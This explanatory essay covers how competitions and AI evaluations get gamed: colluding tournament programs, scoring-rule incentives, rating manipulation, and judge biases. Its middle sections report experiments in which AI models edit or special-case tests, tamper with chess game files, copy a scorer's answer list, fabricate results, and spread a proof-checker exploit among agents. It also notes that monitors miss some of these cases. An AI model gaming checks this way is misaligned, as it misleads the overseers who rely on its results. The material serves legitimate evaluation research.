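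The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each one opened every match with a fixed sequence of cooperations and defections as a password. Because noise could garble the password, the team used error-correcting codes, which add redundant moves so that the message can be recovered despite a few mistakes. Once an ordinary member recognised the team's chosen leader, it cooperated for the rest of the match while the leader defected, which gave the leader 5 points a round and the member nothing. Ordinary members cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else, so a stranger could normally earn no more than 1 point a round from them. The leader played tit for tat against strangers.

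In 2004 the leader scored 13% more than the best program from outside the team. Accounts of the team's size differ. The press report reposted as *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* gives 60 Southampton programs among 223 entries, while Rogers and colleagues describe four teams of 28. A much smaller team can also win, as their simulations with 18 standard strategies and a 10% error rate showed. A leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points a round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider and 2.10 for an ordinary tit for tat. A member of that five-program team won 96% of the tournaments, and a team with a leader and one helper won 48%.

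The team broke no rule, and the University of Southampton (2004) announced that its agents had won by colluding. The organisers had also invited multiple entries, so it is debatable whether they should count this as gaming. Axelrod's ranking showed how well a strategy did against programs written by other people. Southampton's result can't be read that way, because its winning strategy did rather poorly in the same field without helpers.

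This was possible because teams could enter several programs, the schedule guaranteed that every helper would meet the leader, and helpers could add to the leader's total score. Limiting each team to one entry, as earlier tournaments had done, removes the helpers unless nominally separate teams collude. Capping the number of entries is much less effective. The 2005 organisers allowed 20 programs per institution, and Southampton again won the noisy event, by 5%. By then other researchers had copied the idea, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places in the event without noise.

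Eliminating low scorers between rounds is meant to remove helpers, which sacrifice points, and it worked moderately well without noise. Rogers and colleagues found that with noise, the helpers scored well because they could keep cooperating with each other when errors had broken down cooperation among the other programs. Removing the program with the lowest cumulative score after each round made matters worse, and teams of three or more won every simulated tournament. Removing the program with the lowest score in just the latest round cut a five-member team's success rate from 96% to 55%, partly because it made the results more random.

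Organisers could instead ignore matches between programs with the same owner. Helpers could then no longer give points to the leader, but they could still hurt its rivals' scores. Oesterheld's two groups wouldn't solve the problem either, since helpers in one group could give points to a leader in the other and withhold them from its competitors. Scoring every entrant only against opponents written by the organisers would prevent both tactics, but then the contest would no longer show how entrants fare against each other.

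### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

In a forecasting contest, organisers want entrants to report the probabilities they believe for events such as an election result. If an entrant reports a probability *y*, the *Brier score* is (*y* − 1)² when the event happens and *y*² when it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

An entrant that believes the true probability is *p* expects a score of

*p*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *p*)*y*² = (*y* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

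The last term doesn't depend on the report. The first term is zero when *y* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the best (lowest) expected score. Statisticians call such a rule *strictly proper*. An entrant that believes the chance is 60% expects a score of 0.24 if it reports 60% and 0.40 if it reports 100%.

If the score were the distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring, the same entrant would expect 0.48 from an honest report and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Because lower scores are better, anyone whose belief was above one half would then do best to report 100%.

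A prize for the best score removes the incentive to report honestly, even though the score is proper. Suppose an entrant believes an event has a 60% chance and knows that its only rival will report 60%. An honest report would always tie, but a report of 61% would score better whenever the event happens, so the entrant expects to win 60% of the time. This exaggeration worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.0001. A report of 100% would win just as often, so the contest doesn't penalize greater exaggeration.

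*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger distortion. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her opponent reports 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting more than 90% raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%.

Witkowski and colleagues cite Andrew Landgraf as someone who competed this way. He won the 2017 contest on the Kaggle platform to predict college basketball results. The organisers wanted accurate forecasts, but Landgraf built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

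### Lotteries that keep forecasters honest

No fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by counting. With a limited number of yes-or-no events, an entrant can have only finitely many patterns of wins and losses across the possible outcomes, but can report infinitely many probabilities. Some different reports must therefore produce the same pattern, so the honest report can't always be strictly better than the rest.

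Their solution is to make the prize a lottery. Let *R*ᵢ be 1 minus the Brier score of entrant *i*, so that higher is better. With *n* entrants and one event, entrant *i* wins with probability

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R*ᵢ − the average *R* of the other entrants)

Each entrant starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls according to how its score compares with the others'. These chances are never negative and always add up to 1. An entrant can't affect its rivals' scores, so it can improve its chance only by raising its own expected score, which requires honest reporting. In the 60% example, the honest entrant wins half the time, and reporting 100% lowers its chance to 42%. Dividing each score by the total wouldn't work, because the total depends on the outcome, and entrants would have an incentive to bias their reports towards the less likely outcome.

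The drawback of rewarding honesty is that better forecasters often lose. If the true probability is 60%, an entrant that reports it beats a rival that reports 90% only 54.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for one event and two forecasters, no honest mechanism can do better under mild conditions. The problem grows with more entrants, because nobody's chance of winning among *n* entrants can exceed 2/*n*. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time.

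When there are several events, the organisers can use a better method, holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. The events have to be independent, and entrants must not think that information about one bears on another. Forty questions about the same election would protect much less against luck than forty unrelated ones.

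Later work estimates how many events a contest needs. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves that a contest needs at least on the order of log(*n*)/ε² events to reliably choose someone within a margin ε of the best of *n* forecasters. Halving the margin therefore requires four times as many events, while going from 100 entrants to 10,000 only doubles the requirement. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) extend a mechanism that achieves this rate to events that are each strongly correlated with up to *b* others. Their guarantee requires on the order of *b*² log(*n*)/ε² events.

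Organisers seldom award prizes by lottery, and some compromise between paying in proportion to points and paying only the winner. One Metaculus tournament for forecasting programs divided its prize money among the prizewinners in proportion to the squares of their total scores. The leader scored 47% more than the runner-up and received more than twice as much. Squaring scores still rewards risk-taking, though less than winner-take-all does. A guaranteed score of 100 counts as 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 counts as 20,000 on average.

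Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which opened in September 2026, applies the Brier score to predictions about AI. Entrants submit code that estimates whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly, without running the system. A program that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The top-ranked teams present their methods and get a named tier of authorship on the resulting paper. Each submission is scored on up to 1,000 recorded answers, so luck on a single question matters far less than in the two-forecaster example, but a team just below the top group could still gain by exaggerating its probabilities.

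### Elo ratings, cycles and copies

When entrants meet in pairs, organisers usually turn the results into ratings. The *Elo* system, which Arpad Elo designed for chess, predicts that entrant *i* beats entrant *j* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

where *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are their ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. After each match, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls by a constant, often 16 or 32, times the amount by which the result differed from the prediction. Beating a much weaker opponent therefore earns very little.

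The *Bradley–Terry model* gives each entrant a strength *s* and predicts that *i* beats *j* with probability *s*ᵢ/(*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). Setting *s* to 10^(*r*/400), where *r* is the entrant's Elo rating, gives the Elo formula. In practice, analysts usually update Elo ratings after each match but fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results at once.

Both assume that one number per entrant is enough. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the formula implies that A beats C four times as often as it loses. Real results may not follow this pattern. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, as in rock, paper, scissors. Each wins half its matches, so all three get the same rating, and the formula predicts a 50% chance of winning in every match, even though every result is certain.

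Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues found such a cycle among programs that play the board game Go (*Re-evaluating Evaluation*, 2018). One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

Cycles also make ratings easy to manipulate. If a copy of B joins the first example, every pair plays equally often, and the two Bs draw against each other, then A beats two opponents and C loses to two. Fitting the formula to these results gives the following ratings, measured relative to B.

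| Entrant | Beats | Loses to | Points from three matches | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and its copy | C | 2 | +92 |
| B | C | A | 1.5 | 0 |
| Copy of B | C | A | 1.5 | 0 |
| C | A | B and its copy | 1 | −92 |

A comes first although no program has become better or worse. The ratings also predict that A beats C 74% of the time, when A always loses to C. A developer who owns A could therefore take the lead by entering more programs that play like B. Unlike Southampton's helpers, these programs wouldn't need to recognise A or lose to it on purpose.

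Copies can also distort predictions when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which agent A beats B 55% of the time and C 90% of the time, while B beats C 52% of the time. With ten copies of B in the field, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

### Ratings that resist copies

Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which rates entrants using a second, imaginary game. Two players each choose an entrant, or a mixture of entrants with set probabilities, and score according to the odds that their choice beats the other player's. The method finds a Nash equilibrium, which here is a mixture that no other can beat on average. If there are several, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. Each entrant's rating is its average score against that mixture.

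In the three-way cycle, the mixture gives A, B and C a third each, and all three tie. If a copy of B joins, B and its copy split B's third equally, and everyone still ties. If one entrant beats all the others, the mixture consists entirely of that entrant.

The same method can rank entrants on a set of tasks, with one imaginary player choosing entrants and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to results on 54 Atari video games. Human players tied with the best programs, which suggested that earlier claims of better-than-human performance had depended on a selection of games that suited the programs. They also noted that the method is only as good as the entrants and tasks supplied to it, that organisers can't choose how the tasks are weighted, and that a small change in the results can change the mixture abruptly.

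Lanctot and colleagues found these drawbacks serious in practice. On their set of eight Atari programs, Nash averaging based the ranking on four of the 54 games. Adding a human and a program that moved at random changed the selection, and only one of those four games remained. On AgentBench, a set of eight tasks for language models, Nash averaging put most of the weight on the one task where GPT-4 didn't come first, and GPT-4 then tied with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The method also needs scores from different tasks to be on a common scale, and the choice of scale can affect the result.

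One approach treats each task, or each game played, as a voter who ranks the entrants. The organiser can then use voting rules whose properties are already known. An organiser might want any entrant that beats every other in a majority of tasks to come first. Adding copies of an entrant should not change the order of the others. If two separate sets of tasks produce the same winner, combining them should also produce that winner. Only a voting rule that involves some randomness can satisfy both the first and third of these conditions.

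The rule they favour, *maximal lotteries*, meets all three. For each pair of entrants, it counts the tasks on which each does better and takes the difference. It then finds the mixture of entrants that no other mixture beats on these differences. The mathematics resembles Nash averaging, but every task counts because no imaginary opponent chooses among them. To get a full ranking, organisers remove the entrants in the winning mixture and repeat the calculation with the rest. An entrant that wins outright gets its own level in the ranking, and entrants caught in a cycle share one.

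Voting rules ignore the size of a win, so an entrant that leads narrowly on five tasks beats one that leads by a wide margin on the other four. They also count each copy of a task as another vote. Lanctot and colleagues accept this deliberately, so that organisers can give an important task more weight, but it means that whoever chooses the tasks can favour an entrant by adding copies of the tasks it wins. They also compared voting rules with Elo by using about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, to predict the results of 3,000 others. Some voting rules did better than Elo and one did significantly worse.

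Resistance to copies also doesn't prevent collusion. A helper that beats strangers but deliberately loses to its leader has different results from the leader, so the method doesn't treat the two as copies. Identical helpers do count as copies of each other, so adding a second one doesn't help the leader. But the first still gives the leader a win that the rating can't distinguish from a real one.

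## Experiments with automatic scorers

Theory can show that a scorer is open to gaming, but not how often entrants will game it. Researchers have measured the frequency by giving AI models tasks with a known scoring weakness and counting how often the models exploit it. The rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and details of the set-up, many of which contest organisers control.

### Tasks that an honest entrant must fail

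To count gaming, researchers have to distinguish it from honest success. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by making honest success impossible. The researchers altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. If a task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, an altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any submission that passed the tests counted as gaming.

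The experiment used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large open-source programs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems like those set in programming competitions. Each task came in two versions. One changed the expected answer in a single test. The other kept the correct test and added one that contradicted it, so no consistent program could pass both. Eight models attempted the tasks, with access to the test files and up to ten submissions per task.

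OpenAI's GPT-5 gamed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests required one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On LiveCodeBench, it gamed three of the 103 tasks whose tests required one wrong answer (2.9%). Some models edited the tests, which their instructions forbade. Others left the tests unchanged and wrote code that detected them and returned the required wrong answer. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

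These rates apply only to tasks with faulty tests, but real contests do contain some, such as the check that rejected "96.12". Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks have tests that an entrant can pass only by gaming them. An entrant that games 76% of those tests will finish 3.8 percentage points ahead of an equally able entrant that games none, which is enough to separate adjacent entrants on many leaderboards.

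Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, used an unbeatable opponent instead of a faulty test. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any of them. The models entered their moves on a computer that also held the game's files, so they could alter the recorded position or interfere with the opposing program. The researchers counted doing either as gaming.

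OpenAI's o3 did so in 88% of its runs and the earlier o1-preview in 36%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did. Both OpenAI models are *reasoning models*, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would fail.

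### Tasks that an honest entrant can do

METR's 2025 report covers tasks that have honest solutions. On HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks, an early version of o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of its runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems, it did so in about 30% of runs, including every run of one task.

METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with a different harness. METR did not vary these factors separately, so we can't tell from its figures which mattered most.

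METR also searched for gaming differently on RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores, then read every run of the affected kinds of task. That doesn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1, so a language model screened the runs and people checked what it flagged. When METR compared the two methods on the same runs of another model, each missed cases that the other found. Both of o3's rates may therefore be too low.

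*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models with the same harness and the same method of detecting gaming. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of tasks, in which later steps depended on earlier results. The tasks were multi-step jobs in data processing and programming, and each had an honest solution and possible shortcuts. The instructions told models to complete the task and did not mention grading or cheating. A program flagged gaming from the record of commands and files, while a separate check outside the sandbox recomputed the answers. Thaman read 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones, and found three false alarms and no missed cases.

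The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. It found the scorer's list of answers and copied it in two steps. The answers were correct, so a scorer that checked only the output would have given o3 full marks. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file in place of the model it had to build. In its written reasoning, it described this as producing a valid submission in the time available. A justification of this kind appeared in 72% of the gamed runs.

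Models also game scoring outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports tests in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, run 100 times for each result, a sales assistant could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a customer-service agent was supposed to send every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers measured gaming by how much more often the agent withheld the link from a hostile customer than from a friendly one. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some runs in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

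### How a flaw spread among 100 agents

Each entrant in these experiments worked alone, but in a study Google DeepMind published in 2026, agents could see one another's work. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, 100 agents running the company's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical statements, from simple exercises to unsolved problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

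The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted proof. Their instructions said proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to bypass the check would earn "zero credit". The first accepted proof of a statement closed that statement to the other agents.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the statement it is attached to, but the organisers also needed to check that the statement was the one they had set. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that their program used lightweight checks that did not fully establish what a submitted statement meant. After 57 minutes, when the agents had honestly proved 37 statements, one agent found a way to make a hard statement trivial without changing its text. The scorer accepted the result, and the library then showed it to the other agents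 as a successful proof.

Agents that studied the library worked out the method, recorded it in their notes and later passed it on in messages. Within about 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The final score alone, 71 out of 71, would not have revealed how they did it.

Nine agents used the flaw readily, and five more used it after hesitating. Another 24 refused and objected, and the other 62 never noticed it. So 14 of the 38 agents that knew about the flaw used it. Clark reports that some of the five changed course after seeing faked proofs go unpunished, which led them to treat the threatened penalty as a bluff. This fits the idea that even a severe penalty deters nobody if the chance of detection is zero. Others among the five had repeatedly lost problems they were working on honestly.

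One objector traced the faked proofs after losing a difficult problem. It warned other agents, filed bug reports and stopped work until the organisers restored fair conditions. Another confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning and left. Some asked the organisers to withdraw the credit and reopen the problems. Several proposed a better check: comparing the meaning of the final theorem with the intended one in an isolated environment. But no agent could remove a proof, and the researchers read the complaints only after the run ended.

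The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. The percentages are still weak evidence about agents in general, because all 100 ran the same model and influenced each other. None of these accounts describes a comparison run without the shared library or the rule that closed solved problems, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the behaviour.

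The researchers do not think a better checker is enough, because agents find new flaws faster than organisers can patch them one at a time. They would rather keep communication open, monitor it, and give agents rules and sanctions that the agents can apply themselves. Hiding accepted entries until a contest closes would slow the spread of an exploit, but it would also have hidden the evidence that the objectors found. Organisers can read complaints while the contest is running without hiding any evidence.

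### What raised and lowered the rates

Several of the experiments changed one part of the set-up and measured gaming again. All the figures from Zhong and colleagues in this table are for tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Experiment | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest wording replaces the loosest | Zhong and colleagues, LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
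| Strict wording replaces a looser one | Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Adding "Please do not cheat" | METR, one RE-Bench task | o3 | 80% | 80% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to stop and ask for a person | Zhong and colleagues, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Closing off shortcuts | Thaman | Models tested | about 6.5% | about 0.8% |

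**Instructions.** METR tried four additions to the instructions for one task. It ran o3 20 times with each and counted how often o3 planned in its first response to game the task. Rogero reproduces the results. The rate was 70% when o3 was asked not to "reward hack", and also when it was told that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. It was 95% when o3 was asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. A difference of 10 percentage points is two runs out of 20, so these figures do not show that any of the additions helped or hurt.

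The strictest wording used by Zhong and colleagues told models to look for flawed tests, to stop if they found one, and not to shape their code around it. This almost eliminated GPT-5's gaming on LiveCodeBench and cut o3's from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest version asked for a function that followed the specification and passed all the tests. Both versions forbade editing the tests, so this ban alone was not enough to prevent gaming.

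Describing the situation and saying what to do instead may help, but this can't be the whole explanation. Strict wording made much less difference on SWE-bench, and in a rerun of the chess experiment, just asking o3 not to cheat cut its cheating rate from 72% to 12%. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues forbade the exact exploit they were measuring, gaming fell almost to zero in the sales setting but only slightly in the programming ones. They point out that organisers can't forbid an exploit they haven't thought of.

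Under the strict wording, models were supposed to stop when they found a bad test, but the harness kept sending back failed results until they ran out of turns. Zhong and colleagues added a phrase that models could use to end the attempt and flag the task for a person. The OpenAI models then gamed the tests far less, but the change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the original, solvable tasks fell by a relatively small amount.

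Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the effect of offering a way out varied. In one of their settings, a model had to complete several written tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. When models were allowed to skip that task, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, for which it fell to 7%. A similar option reduced gaming less when a programming test was wrong, and some models gamed slightly more with a way out than without one.

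In an ordinary contest, stopping earns no more than failing, so an entrant that cares only about points has no reason to stop. Organisers could award points for correctly reporting a broken task. They would then need to check the reports, or entrants could claim that every hard task was broken.

**Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests cut successful gaming on the altered SWE-bench tasks almost to zero, but it also lowered honest scores on the original tasks, because programmers learn from tests. Letting entrants read the tests but not change them restored the honest scores. Read-only access worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly gamed by editing tests, but entrants could still write code to suit the tests they had read. Allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average honest score from 80% to 83% and the average rate of gaming from 33% to 38%.

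Thaman closed off shortcuts, for example by removing the scorer's files from the entrant's computer. Gaming fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, and honest success did not fall. But entrants may look for another route. Rogero describes agents that tried other commands after the developers of the Qwen models blocked some of the agents' access to the code-hosting site GitHub.

Organisers have to catch whatever gaming they can't prevent. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read the records of gamed runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench tasks. In one case they missed, the entrant had kept a faulty behaviour that the task told it to fix, and said this preserved compatibility with older programs.

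**Difficulty.** Zhong and colleagues found more gaming on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, whereas Thaman found that models that almost never gamed standard tasks did so more often on harder variants. No honest solution existed in the first experiment, so an easier task was mainly one that a model could understand, and therefore fake, with less work. In Thaman's experiment, an honest solution to a harder task took more work, which made the shortcut more attractive. Thaman's result is the better guide to a contest in which most tasks can be solved honestly.

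Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scored well on practice problems. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, and it gamed 13.9% of Thaman's tasks. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but relied mainly on worked examples, gamed 0.6%. The models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

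Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after such training. The rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in every pair, and the increase was much larger in programming settings than elsewhere. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough into a task to game it. Rogero describes another test, in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research led o3 to believe that the user wanted one thing and the scorer would reward another. o3 strongly favoured what the scorer would reward, and did so more as its training progressed. This supports METR's view that the habit comes from training.

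Newer models don't always game more than older ones. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, more capable models generally gamed more, but newer Claude models gamed less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero cites the SpecBench benchmark, on which more capable models gamed less. He also reports METR's 2026 finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the scoring in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks. The 0% that Thaman measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore not hold for other Claude models or other tasks.

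### Whether the experiments overstate gaming

One objection to these experiments is that they invite the behaviour they measure. In *ImpossibleBench* and the chess games, a model that behaves honestly has to accept failure. METR showed models the scoring program, and accepts that a model might treat a task as a game in which finding unconventional solutions is part of the challenge. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* distinguishes what a model does when honesty conflicts with success, as in the chess games, from what it does when it doesn't have to choose between them.

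Thaman's results suggest that the objection is partly right. With honest solutions available and neutral instructions, the highest rate of gaming was 13.9%, far below the 76% and 88% on the impossible tasks. Those higher figures are poor estimates of how often a model games ordinary work, but the design doesn't fully explain them, since several models still gamed tasks they could have done honestly. Zhong and colleagues also ran their monitors on the original SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench tasks, with unaltered tests. They read some of the flagged runs, and most of those were real gaming.

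Unclear instructions could also inflate the rates, because a model may game a task without realising that this is unwanted. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reply that in most of their settings at least one model had a low rate. This shows that a model could understand what the task required, though not that every model did.

The rates could also be too low, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw models mention such a suspicion, but for most of the leading models they could see only summaries of the reasoning or none of it. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some cases.

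The objection is weaker for contests than for everyday use. In a contest, a losing entrant normally does have to choose between honesty and success, and entrants can often see their scores and try again. A public league with a visible scorer and opponents too strong for most entrants is close to Palisade's experiment.

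## Experiments with human and AI judges

When a human or AI judge chooses between two speeches or sales pitches, an entrant can gain points from anything that sways the verdict, such as the position, length or wording of its answer. Researchers have measured many of these effects by changing one feature of an answer and having the answer judged again.

### The order of the answers

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second in a comparison. To measure it, researchers show the judge every pair of answers in both orders. If the judge ignores position and has to pick a winner, the first answer should win half the time.

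Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges this way on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with answers that human experts had already compared. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points. The difference was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B, so with Qwen as judge the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time. The researchers switched off the judges' built-in reasoning, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason before they answer.

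A judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can still average near half, because the errors cancel out. Norman and colleagues therefore counted how often swapping the answers changed the winner. For the median judge, this happened on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and on 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38% between the two sets, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Small models can be far worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that Llama3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of 1,120 swapped pairs.

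The same model can favour different positions in different experiments, so an organiser can't correct for its bias using a published figure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of articles, it favoured the second position in 273 of the 329 cases where position affected its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 794 of 908 such cases, although Norman and colleagues had found it only 4 points away from an even split.

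The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and call the pair a draw if the verdicts disagree. Suppose two equally good entrants meet 100 times, and the judge decides 80 pairs on quality and gives the other 20 to whichever answer comes first. An entrant that always comes first wins 60 to 40, but judging both orders and scoring disagreements as draws makes the result 50 to 50. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which correcting for position raised a judge's consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

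When swapping the order of two answers changes a judge's verdict, calling the pair a draw loses little information. For the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the verdict in the original order matched the correct answer on 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after the swap, but on only 47–51% of those whose verdict changed. The main drawback is that judging both orders takes twice as many verdicts. Judging each pair once in random order avoids this and is fair on average, but chance affects each result more.

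The order in which judges see the answers matters most when the competitors are closely matched. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran a comparison between two models of clearly different strength ten times in each order, with two judges. The same model won every time, even though the judges changed their verdicts on individual answers. The experiment did not test closely matched models at scale, where a small bias can reverse places on a leaderboard.

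Repeating the judging in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1, and also the most biased by position.

### Length

*Length bias*, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. It was a serious problem in earlier judges. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one model to answer the same questions more briefly or at greater length. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on that request.

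They corrected for length by fitting a formula that predicts the judge's verdict from the identity of the model, the difference in length between the answers and the difficulty of the question. They then used the formula to estimate how often each model would win if both answers were equally long. With the correction, the same model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction can remove some deserved credit, because a longer answer may contain more useful information.

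Newer judges show much less bias toward longer answers. Norman and colleagues tested 21, and for all of them the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) ranked answers from five models and found that the longer one won 53.7% of 149,290 implied comparisons. That corresponds to about 26 rating points under the Elo formula, though some of the longer answers may have been better.

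Both measurements used answers that nobody had padded to win. They show that length predicts little in an ordinary set of answers, but an entrant might still gain by adding a page. Organisers can check this by repeating the 2024 experiment with their own judge, using a short and a long version of the same answer.

### Judges that favour their own work

A language model that judges its own answers may show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate them higher than their quality deserves. In the 2023 study that introduced MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more.

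A model that prefers its own answer may be right to do so. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, to separate justified preference from bias. Much of strong models' preference for their own answers was justified, because those answers were better. But when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its wrong answer. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced this harmful preference.

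Excluding an entrant's own model from judging doesn't fully solve the problem. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour models trained on text that the judge, or a related model, had written. Organisers may not know what text an entrant's developer used for training.

A panel of judges from several companies limits the influence of any one company. Panels are also supposed to be more accurate, because a majority can outvote a judge that makes a mistake. This works well only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families. One task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each item, 100 people had given answers, and Kohli counted the majority answer as correct.

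If *k* judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. Kohli measured φ = 0.391 on this task, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. No panel with the same average correlation can exceed 1/0.391, about 2.6, however many judges join it. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

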